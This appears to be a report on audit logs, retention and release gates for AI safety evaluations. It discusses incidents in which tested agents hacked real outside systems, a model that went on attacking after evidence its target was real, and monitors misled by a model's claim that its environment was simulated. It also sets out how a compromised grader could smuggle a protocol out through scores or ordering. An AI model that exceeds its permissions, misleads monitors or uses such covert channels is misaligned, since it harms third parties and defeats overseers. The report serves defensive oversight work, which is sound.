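Anthropic generally stores the records of its benchmark tests, and these contained unread evidence of its three incidents from as early as April. It began reviewing the records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and it had identified all three incidents by the next day. The company acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

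The review of 141,006 runs missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. According to a later alignment assessment by Anthropic, its staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including this one, in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant material in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

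Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The July search missed the January incident because it covered only the 141,006 runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, and the company's beliefs about its network were the original error. Reading those runs more carefully would not have uncovered the incident, but a register of the measured network state of every run probably would have, because staff could have listed all the runs with an open connection. Organisations should therefore make a full inventory of their runs before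 they start searching, and be able to explain how they know it is complete.

The larger scan is better evidence, but finding four known incidents again is a fairly weak test. A scan that catches only 80 per cent of incidents would find all four about 41 per cent of the time, even if its designers had known nothing about them.

#### When the transcript misleads the reader

A reviewer can also misread the right transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The monitors did catch the other incidents. Human and automated reviewers should therefore use commands and network records to establish what a model did before they read its explanation.

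Anthropic's staff had taken the models' statements too much at face value. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should have avoided such strong claims.

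Full transcripts made this correction possible. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues ran similar experiments on the transcript from AISI. They made 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Hashes or a short incident summary would not have been enough to run these experiments.

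#### AISI's search of past tests

AISI also began auditing its past evaluations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, but gives no findings. Those transcripts average about 100 messages each, while the 122 runs in the July exercise average roughly 1,700 and total more than 212,000. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 15 working weeks to read the July exercise and more than five years to read the older transcripts.

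Software has to do most of the reading, and UK AISI has some experience with this. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it systematically analysed 6,390 transcripts for problems such as refusals and faulty tools. UK AISI also says that staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability tests to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. These reviews protect the accuracy of the results, but a reviewer looking for inflated scores could easily miss an agent that contacted a stranger and still failed the task.

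Reading transcripts during a run is better still, because someone can then stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An operator also needs old logs, because a live monitor detects only what its designers thought to look for.

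### How long to keep the content

Anthropic found the January incident in August. Under a six-month retention limit, it would have deleted the transcript by the end of July. The SC Media commentary lists expired logs and unrecorded configuration changes among the reasons evaluators struggle to trace old faults. But keeping records longer also has risks, because a hazardous protocol stays hazardous and a growing archive is a more attractive target for thieves.

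An operator can keep the two parts of a split log for different periods. The open record is small enough to keep for decades. At 300 bytes per entry, a record of the four million messages that AISI scanned would take up about 1.2 gigabytes. The operator could delete the encrypted content after a fixed period, perhaps two years for weapons-related text, but suspend deletion whenever someone reports a fault that might affect that content.

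If each item has its own encryption key, the operator can delete the item by destroying that key. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. The hash chain remains intact because it never contained the content. Destroying the salt as well prevents anyone from using the old hash to confirm a guess about the content.

An auditor can check that two people recorded the destruction, but can't verify that nobody copied the key or the decrypted file beforehand. Matching a file to its hash shows that someone still has it, but no equivalent test shows that they don't. Limiting who can obtain a decrypted copy therefore does more good than an elaborate deletion procedure.

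#### Illegal images

The case for early deletion is stronger for child abuse images. If ministers set a retention period under the UK's testing law, they could reasonably let authorised testers keep an image until a second grader has checked the score and any disagreement is settled, which should take weeks at most. The open record would still show the score, the model version, the filter's decision and everyone who had viewed the image.

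In principle, an authorised tester could recreate a deleted image from the prompt, the exact model and the random number that started the process. But anyone else with those details could do the same, so the operator should delete them on the same schedule as the image.

A *perceptual hash* could help trace a leak after the material is deleted. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so online services use it to recognise known abuse images. But in 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye showed that a neural network could turn hashes from PhotoDNA, a widely used system, back into rough thumbnails, so perceptual hashes belong in the encrypted store or with an authorised body such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

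### Who audits the auditors

An outside audit can be thorough and still miss the main failures if the organisation under review sets the audit's scope. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They published 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own report, but that period excluded the warnings of May and June, which were some of the best opportunities to prevent the breach.

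Anthropic gave METR broader terms, which let it examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let Anthropic's employees give it confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. An auditor would be safer with a contractual right to continue.

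AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. It makes sense for a public evaluator to accept the same scrutiny as the companies it tests. But METR is now reviewing incidents at all three organisations, so any blind spot in its methods could affect every review. A second auditor could repeat part of the work, using transcripts that METR did not select.

Auditors should choose their own samples from the open record. If 1 per cent of the entries don't match their content, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. The same method is almost useless for finding rare incidents. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, and a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of including any of them. An auditor looking for incidents has to search every run, with tools such as Inspect Scout and Transect, which UK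 AISI has released as open source.

Because auditors who open the encrypted content see the raw material, they should work inside the controlled environment under the same copying limits as everyone else, and the log should record what they view. An operator with something to hide could use those entries to work out what the auditor suspects, so the system should encrypt the item numbers in them and withhold the key from the operator until the review is over.

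## What may leave, and how the release gate decides

Auditors can work inside the controlled environment, but regulators, other researchers and the public will usually see only what leaves it. The operator has to decide which kinds of output to allow before choosing filters to check them. A single number needs little checking because it is too short to contain a sensitive protocol, but outsiders can learn little from it.

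### From one average to the full transcripts

In the chemistry test, the possible outputs range from a few bits to tens of megabytes.

| Output | What outsiders learn | What can leak | Maximum content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average score | How capable the model is overall | Almost nothing | Under 9 bits |
| A score for each answer | Which questions the model handles well | Which dangerous topics are worth asking about | Under 6 kilobytes |
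| One of 16 fixed categories for each answer | Roughly why it earned its score | Which answers are complete or nearly so | 10 kilobytes |
| Redacted reasons of up to 600 characters | How the grader reached each score | Passages the filter missed; words a chemist can guess | 12 megabytes |
| Summaries of up to 900 characters | What each answer contained | Dangerous steps in new words | 18 megabytes |
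| Full transcripts | Everything | Everything | 60 megabytes or more |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which a program uses every possible value to smuggle data out. An average from 1.00 to 5.00 can take 401 values, so it carries log₂ 401, or about 8.6 bits. The 20,000 scores, at about 2.3 bits each, carry at most about 46,000 bits. The grader's reasons are usually about thirty words long, but their capacity depends on the longest text the system accepts. If the limit is 600 characters, 20,000 reasons can hold 12 million characters, or about 12 megabytes, which is roughly 2,000 times as much as the scores can carry.

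Researchers often need more detail than an average but less than a full list of scores. An average of 2.0 could mean that every answer scored 2, or that 15,000 scored 1 and 5,000 scored 5. A model with 5,000 top-scoring answers would be far more dangerous. Publishing the number of answers at each score would show the difference, and those five counts contain only about 53 bits of information.

The grader could replace some of its free text with codes from a fixed list, such as "key quantity missing" or "textbook knowledge only". Outsiders could then see whether it was giving high scores for textbook chemistry, provided the list already included that code. A code for "other" would show how often none of the listed codes fit.

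Redacted text and summaries can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. However, redaction leaves the original wording in place wherever the filter fails to recognise a hazard. A model-written summary removes most of the original wording but may state a dangerous step more clearly than the answer did. The summary may also be wrong, and a reader without the original can't tell.

Full transcripts are the only output that lets outsiders repeat the grading from scratch. Transcripts of a hazardous test should normally go only to another controlled environment.

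Some useful research needs only very narrow outputs. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 project in which outside researchers asked whether the video platform Dailymotion was amplifying sexually suggestive videos. The researchers developed their code on mock data, the company approved the code, and they received only the result. It showed that Dailymotion's algorithms didn't disproportionately amplify such videos. The arrangement avoided a long legal review, but the company could have refused the question.

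### Why a small output can still do harm

A six-kilobyte limit would stop anyone from smuggling out all the answers or the model's weights. But six kilobytes is enough for a protocol of about 1,000 words, which a compromised grader could encode in the scores. Rescoring a sample with a different grader could expose this, because scores that encode a message would bear little relation to the answers.

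The order of a list can also carry a message. The order of 20,000 items could encode about 257,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes, more than five times the capacity of the scores. The gate should therefore sort the list by question number, and the operator should fix those numbers before the run.

A short message can also be dangerous because of what its reader already knows. Someone with an almost complete protocol may need only a temperature or the name of a catalyst. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of a million. If outsiders are allowed to write questions and see the score for each, one could submit many versions of the same protocol and use the scores to find the best version. The operator can prevent this by rejecting near-identical questions and giving question writers only average scores.

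Averages can also reveal individual scores, if someone compares the averages of two sets that differ by one answer. In the full set of 20,000, one answer changes the average by at most 0.0002, which rounding to two decimal places will usually hide. In a group of 50, it can change the average by up to 0.08. The gate therefore needs a minimum group size and a record of earlier releases to compare with each new request.

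### The checks in order

A gate should run the checks that take the least work first, so that fewer items reach the ones that take more. It starts with a *format check*, which compares each file with a fixed description of the expected output. OpenSAFELY, a British service for research on patient records, normally reviews only eight file types, including web pages and images. A safety test can be stricter and accept only a table containing a question number, a whole-number score from 1 to 5 and a reason of limited length. The check would reject extra columns, attachments and invisible characters, but it can't distinguish a harmless reason from a dangerous one.

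*Pattern rules* then search the text for things like chemical registry numbers, quantities with units, passwords and long runs of the letters A, C, G and T, which may be DNA sequences. In the chemistry test, the most useful rule would probably compare each reason with the answer it discusses and block any reason that copies, say, eight words in a row. This would catch long quotations but miss paraphrases and short quotations, such as one reagent and one temperature.

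A *classifier*, a model trained on examples of hazardous and harmless text, can recognise some paraphrases. It scores how hazardous each reason seems, and the gate blocks any reason that scores above a chosen threshold. A small classifier can process 20,000 reasons quickly, but it may do badly on subjects missing from its training examples. Many of the training examples are themselves hazardous, so the operator should train the classifier inside the environment.

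Next, a language model reviews the remaining reasons according to written instructions. It can read each reason alongside the question and answer, which helps it catch comments such as "the second step needs a lower temperature" that look harmless alone but could correct a dangerous protocol. The model should return only a fixed verdict (pass, block or refer to a person), since a written explanation would itself need to be checked before release. Text in the item may mislead the model, for example with instructions addressed to it.

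The human release approver sees the items the filters referred, plus a random sample of those they passed. If the filters referred 1,000 of the 20,000 reasons, two people who each read all 1,000 at half a minute per reason would need about 17 hours in total. That is manageable, whereas it would take them about a month if they both read all 20,000.

Finally, the operator can release the results in stages. A few vetted researchers could receive them first, while specialists search them for leaks, and publication could follow some weeks later. If they find a leak before publication, the small group can agree to delete its copies, whereas nobody can recall a file from the public internet.

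Research centres have had mixed experience with staged release. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisations that hold confidential data, recommends a single check by default. Some centres introduced a light check before researchers could share early results and a full check before publication, but over time the light check became so strict that staff were effectively doing the same review twice. Staged release makes more sense for hazardous results, provided that the specialists try to extract something dangerous instead of just repeating the approver's reading.

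#### What happens to a blocked item

A blocked item should stay inside the environment, but the operator can release the score without the reason, replace the reason with a category code, black out a passage, or refer the item to a person. The category code is a good default because it keeps some of the explanation without releasing any free text.

Letting the grader rewrite a blocked reason once, then using a category code if that fails too, is more sensible than letting it rewrite until a version passes. Repeated rewriting amounts to searching for wording that the filter misses. Suppose the filter misses a hazardous reason one time in ten and judges each version independently. If the grader submits ten versions and all are hazardous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will get through.

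Blocking would probably also leave readers with the fewest explanations for the high scores, which they most need to check. The operator should publish the number of explanations blocked at each score so that readers know how much is missing.

### How research centres check outputs

Secure research centres have long run release gates for confidential records, and some use fixed rules. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* bars any table, chart or text that includes a count below 10, even zero. Reviewers reject requests that break the rule, and researchers must resubmit them. The Czech national health information system also uses a threshold of 10, but its staff can merge or otherwise modify small groups, according to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*. The system's management must also approve final publication.

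Fixed rules are easy to apply, but they block some harmless results. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer of that organ. That zero reveals nothing private, whereas a zero showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there.

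Many centres therefore treat the rules as guidelines, an approach known as *principles-based* checking. Researchers can request an exception if they show that the output is safe and important and explain why the case is unusual. A checker then decides. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) acknowledges that this takes longer and needs specialist training. Green and colleagues recommend the approach anyway, partly because they found that centres with supposedly fixed rules all make informal exceptions.

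A safety test needs both fixed rules and judgement to decide what may leave. Fixed rules suit scores and counts, where almost any departure from the expected format is suspicious. Written reasons require judgement, because the same sentence can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another.

#### Who does the checking

At OpenSAFELY, researchers first check their own results and explain what each file shows. Two checkers then independently review the files and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, as the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes. Green and colleagues prefer that the second checker review only what the first has passed, which saves time, but they warn that the second may become overconfident. For hazardous text, independent review seems worth the extra time.

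Other centres have weaker release checks. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a system in which one person, usually appointed by the project's own chief investigator, approves each project's outputs. The system keeps a copy of every exported file, which would help staff investigate a leak but not reverse it. *The challenges of replication* describes a British health-data environment, the GMCR, whose rules required a second analyst to check results before export. The software did not enforce this rule, but the operators planned to add enforcement in the next version.

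#### Errors and workload

Researchers often make mistakes when they check their own outputs. According to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, badly redacted low counts account for about 20 per cent of rejected outputs, and researchers sometimes describe a redaction method correctly but apply it wrongly. Checkers caught these mistakes, but there is much less evidence about the ones they miss. Green and colleagues found no agreement on how to measure a checking team's performance. One measure they list is the number of outputs that one checker missed and another caught.

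Software can do some of the checking. Preen and colleagues developed SACRO, which tests tables and statistical models as researchers produce them and marks each result as pass, fail or review. A pass means only that the output met a minimum set of checks, and a person still decides whether to release it. The tool doesn't yet compare tables with one another, so it can't detect someone extracting a value from the difference between two releases.

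*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a case study from the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland. Staff there ran the tool on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. This is encouraging for routine tables, but the comparison doesn't show how much both the tool and the human missed.

A shortage of trained checkers already limits the growth of research centres, and most requests they receive are far smaller than the chemistry test. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports a median of two requests per project across 84 projects, and a target of answering within seven days. Green and colleagues advise centres to check statistics instead of whole papers, and found little guidance on checking text. The centres' experience is therefore a better guide to releasing scores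 than to releasing 20,000 written reasons.

A minimum group size protects privacy because one person's secret is hard to pick out of a large group, but it doesn't protect against the release of dangerous instructions in the same way. If 50 answers all recommend the same dangerous step, a summary of them may well state that step more clearly and confidently than any single answer.

### Clio: reading conversations and releasing only groups

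*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to release information from text that nobody outside a small team may read. The system processes private conversations with Claude and shows analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations.

A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names, places and other identifying details. Another program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm groups answers with similar numbers. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads 50 answers from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the group from its neighbours. Claude then arranges the groups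 under broader topics for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model that reads the conversations has instructions to leave out private information.
- The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes the groups has similar instructions to leave out private information.
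- An automated auditor, which is another prompted model, reads the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts prevents one talkative user from filling a whole group. A safety test would also need a minimum number of distinct questions, since 50 answers to the same question are not really a group. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish Clio's minimums. They also keep the number of groups secret, because people coordinating many accounts could use that number to work out how much activity would escape notice.

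#### The privacy audit

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage for 5,000 conversations. They scored texts from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and treated 3 or above as acceptable. A score of 3 means that a text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10 per cent |
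| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5 per cent |
| Descriptions of groups | None |

Almost all the group descriptions scored 5 and the rest scored 4. This is a large improvement, but an automated auditor assigned the scores. If the auditor failed to recognise some kind of private information, it could miss the same leak both when removing groups and when scoring the result.

The team tested the auditor on 1,237 group descriptions, after inserting fictional private details into 630 of them. It classified 98 per cent correctly, which leaves about 25 errors, but the overall figure doesn't separate missed leaks from false alarms.

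The team also used artificial conversations to check whether the descriptions were accurate. Clio assigned 94 per cent of 19,476 conversations about ordinary subjects to the correct broad topic, and 84 per cent of a similar number about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the difference to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which probably also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations. A safety test would contain mostly harmful subjects, so the lower figure is more relevant.

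When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. These protections hide rare events, and a single conversation may be the one that matters. A testing organisation has the same problem. One complete protocol among 20,000 answers could be the most important result, but grouped summaries would probably not show it.

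#### Opening the system to outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design studies using the system, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

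Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. They altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the descriptions in each study and told the researchers why. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that, where descriptions revealed misuse, staff withheld only those showing how users had got around Claude's safeguards and left in what those users had been trying to do.

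The same distinction would work well in the chemistry test. The sentence "The answer gave a workable purification method" explains the high score to outsiders, and the method itself can stay inside. Clio's original instructions are nearly the opposite of what a gate for hazardous answers needs. They tell the models to remove identities but to describe harmful content specifically, because Anthropic wants to detect misuse.

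Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases. Even model-written summaries therefore need to be checked for copied wording.

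The pilot was slow and expensive, and its protections made mistakes hard to find because nobody could read the conversations to check whether a category described them fairly. The answers also depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

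Anthropic also warns that the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems. Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and when asked to find a fault in every conversation, it will. A grader that has to explain every score could do the same. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", which would be useful in any list of fixed categories.

Several other AI companies have built comparable systems. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that most rely on similar layers of redaction, grouping and automated review, and that these layers can all fail at once. One system, Urania, instead offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

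### What a public report needs

The operator also needs a way to judge whether outsiders are getting enough information, because a gate that released nothing would be safe but useless to them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and non-profit organisations. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each.

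The criteria cover what a reader would need to interpret a score:

- **The threat:** which danger the test concerns, and what result would show that a model has or lacks the capability.
- **The test:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the scoring rules, and how well the graders agree.
- **The model:** the exact version, the safeguards in force, and how testers tried to bring out its best performance.
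- **The results:** averages, ranges and uncertainty, with a human score or another point of comparison.
- **The conclusion:** what the developer infers, what evidence would change its mind, and any notable disagreement among those who interpreted the results.

Very little of this is hazardous. In the chemistry test, a few pages of description and a small table of numbers would satisfy most of the criteria without releasing any of the 20,000 reasons. The standard even encourages some statistics that research centres usually forbid, such as the highest value in a group. Centres withhold that value because it may describe one person, but in a safety test the highest score is important and reveals nothing about the protocol that received it.

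One criterion requires an example question and answer, which is harder to provide safely. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to black out major parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Their invented example omits the name of a pathogen and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but it shows how many steps the answer contained and includes a note that the question was of roughly average difficulty.

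A redacted example shows what the task was, but readers can't tell whether the hidden steps would work. If the grader gave a high score to confident nonsense, the redacted version would look as impressive as a correct answer. Withholding the steps protects the public, but it also keeps readers from catching the grader's mistakes.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details missing from its report to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A developer that does this loses no points for withholding the details. The value of the statement depends on what the independent body checked. "We compared 200 scores with the answers and disagreed with 14" would be much more informative than "we have reviewed the material".

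STREAM assesses only the reporting, so even a perfect score would not show that the test was good. A badly designed test can score well if the report gives readers enough information to see its flaws. Version 1 covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for red teaming or trials with human participants.

None of the 28 criteria covers how the developer filtered the results before publication. A report on a test with a release gate should also give the filter's version, the number of items it blocked at each score, and an estimate of how many hazardous items it let through. The first two are in the log, but the estimate requires a separate experiment because the filter keeps no record of hazards it missed.

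## Measuring how much a filter misses

To measure how much a filter misses, testers must run it on items that people have already classified as hazardous or harmless. *Recall* is the share of hazardous items that the filter stops, and the *miss rate* is the share it lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it stops.

In the chemistry test, 400 of the 20,000 written reasons are hazardous. On average, about four of them get out if the filter has 99 per cent recall, and about 40 if it has 90 per cent. An operator may care more about the chance that none get out. If misses are independent, that chance is 0.99^400, or less than 2 per cent, at 99 per cent recall. At 99.9 per cent recall it is still only 67 per cent.

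### False alarms and the review load

Recall means little by itself, because a filter that stopped everything would score 100 per cent. The operator can raise a classifier's recall by lowering its blocking threshold, but this also stops more harmless items. The chemistry test has 19,600 harmless reasons, so even a modest false alarm rate means a lot of reading. The table assumes 99 per cent recall and half a minute to read each stopped item.

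| False alarm rate | Harmless reasons stopped | All reasons stopped | Reading time | Share of stopped reasons that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 196 | 592 | 5 hours | 67% |
| 5% | 980 | 1,376 | 11 hours | 29% |
| 20% | 3,920 | 4,316 | 36 hours | 9% |

The last column is the filter's *precision*. It falls quickly when hazards are rare, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows this effect in a check of language-model graders. Twenty models gave 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, and the graders flagged 352 as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did. The published error rates imply that only about 26 of the 352 were actually harmful. A release approver working through such a queue would find about 12 harmless items for every hazardous one, and might well start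 approving items out of habit.

According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, the company chose to favour recall in its biology classifier. It set the threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content, and accepted that about a quarter of what the classifier flagged would be about something else. A release gate should probably also favour recall, since a wrongly blocked reason causes a delay of half a minute, while nobody can take back a published protocol.

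### What a test with no misses proves

A filter that misses 2 per cent of hazards would still stop every item in a test of 100 hazardous items about 13 per cent of the time. Its measured recall would then be 100 per cent.

The test does put a limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of stopping n independent items in a row is (1 − m)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of m that makes the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

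m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Hazardous test items, all stopped | Highest miss rate still plausible | Leaks that would mean among 400 hazards |
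|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 211 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Less than 1 |

The first row comes from a real test in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026), which describes a system that restricts which tools an AI agent can use. Sidik and Rokach added an optional filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to check the agent's text, and tried it on four dangerous responses and three harmless ones. It classified all seven correctly, which they report as a 100 per cent detection rate and no false alarms. But samples this small are also compatible with recall as low as 47 per cent and a false alarm rate as high as 63 per cent. The filter did raise a false alarm elsewhere in their testing, when it classed the tags around an ordinary tool call as violent crime.

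Sidik and Rokach call their 11-item test of another classifier in the system a "smoke test" and plan to replace it with one of at least 200 items. The seven-item test of the filter is also only a smoke test, but its method is worth copying. The model under test produced dangerous text on some runs and refused on others, so they saved the dangerous responses and tested the filter on that fixed set.

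The formula assumes that the test items are independent. Three hundred items made by rewording ten protocols 30 times each are not independent, because a filter that recognises a protocol will probably recognise most rewordings of it. They may provide little more evidence than ten items, which would leave a miss rate of 26 per cent plausible.

If the filter misses one item, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing 99.9 per cent recall takes roughly 4,740 items instead of 2,995. The tester has to fix the number of items in advance, because adding more until the result looks good will eventually produce a passing result.

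The upper limit depends on how many items were tested, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the miss rate. If one filter stops all of 100 items and another stops all of 1,000, their limits are 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent, but nothing in the results suggests that the first filter misses ten times as much. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. It recommends combining the result with other knowledge about the risk. For a release filter, that includes the record of similar filters, which is mostly poor.

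Large test sets are hard to obtain. The chemistry test contains only 400 hazardous reasons, too few to demonstrate 99.9 per cent recall from its material alone. Finding even 300 by reading at random would take about 15,000 reasons, or 125 hours of work. A set of 2,995 would also be one of the most dangerous files in the controlled environment. For most gates, 99 per cent is about the highest recall an operator can realistically demonstrate.

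### Sampling what the gate has passed

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a large collection for documents relevant to a case. Software chooses which documents people read, and somebody has to estimate how many relevant ones remain unread. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of them.

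A release gate can use the same method on items it has passed but not yet released. If a reviewer reads 3,000 passed reasons and finds none hazardous, the upper limit is 0.1 per cent, or about 20 hazardous reasons among 20,000. That reading takes 25 hours, and the result is still compatible with a filter that misses 5 per cent of the 400 hazards. If the reviewer recognises only four in five hazards, the upper limit rises to about 25 hazardous reasons.

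Legal reviewers came to favour samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin would be useless here, since the hazardous reasons make up only 2 per cent of the total even if the gate stops none of them. If the operator finds no hazards in such a sample, however, that result limits the number remaining to about 25, which is a tighter bound than the standard margin suggests. The operator should report that number instead of the margin.

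Repeating a check until it passes makes the pass less reliable. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes reviewers who draw a sample, retrain the software if the sample contains a relevant document, and try again. They are more likely to stop at a sample that is unusually clean by chance. Suppose 40 hazardous reasons remain among 20,000 and each check covers 500. A single check has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. If retraining achieves nothing, the chance that at least one of five checks finds none is about 90 per cent.

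Sampling equal numbers of stopped and passed items causes a less obvious error. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 reasons, of which 300 are hazardous, and passes 19,000, of which 100 are hazardous. Its miss rate is 25 per cent, because it passes 100 of the 400 hazardous reasons. A tester who reads 500 from each group will find about 150 hazardous reasons among the stopped ones and two or three among the passed ones. If the tester pools the results without weighting them, the miss rate appears to be below 2 per cent. To correct this, the tester has to give each passed item 19 times the weight of a stopped one, and the estimate then depends heavily on the two or three hazardous reasons found in the passed group.

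The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many hazards they both missed. Suppose two reviewers work separately. One finds 300 hazardous reasons, the other finds 320, and 240 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 80 per cent of the first one's hazards. If the second reviewer also found 80 per cent of all hazards, there are 320 ÷ 0.8, or 400, in total. Together the reviewers found 380, so about 20 remain. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If they both overlook the same subtle hazards, the true number will be higher. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate version of this method to legal review, and it worked well in simulations.

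A model trained to predict the filter's mistakes could direct reviewers to the items the filter most likely got wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) reports that such models can identify errors on kinds of data they weren't trained on, but that they help less as the filter gets better. Compared with trusting the filter, one inexpensive version gained 14 percentage points on the filter it helped most and about one point on the filter it helped least. This is a good way to find leaks, but the operator can't use the results to calculate the limits above because the reviewed items aren't a random sample.

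### Seeded items

To test the gate with *seeded items*, the operator mixes a known number of marked hazardous reasons, say 100, with the real ones and counts how many the gate stops. The release software keeps a list of the marked items and, just before release, removes any the gate missed so that they don't leak. If the human approver can't tell which items are seeds, the exercise tests the approver as well as the software.

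Seeds give too high an estimate of recall when they are easier to spot than real hazards. Suppose that 70 per cent of the 400 real hazards are blatant, such as a copied list of quantities, and 30 per cent are subtle, such as a remark that one step should be cooler. If the filter stops 99 per cent of the blatant hazards and 70 per cent of the subtle ones, its true recall is about 90 per cent and about 39 hazards get out. But if the person writing the seeds thinks only of blatant examples, the measured recall will be 99 per cent, which implies only about four leaks.

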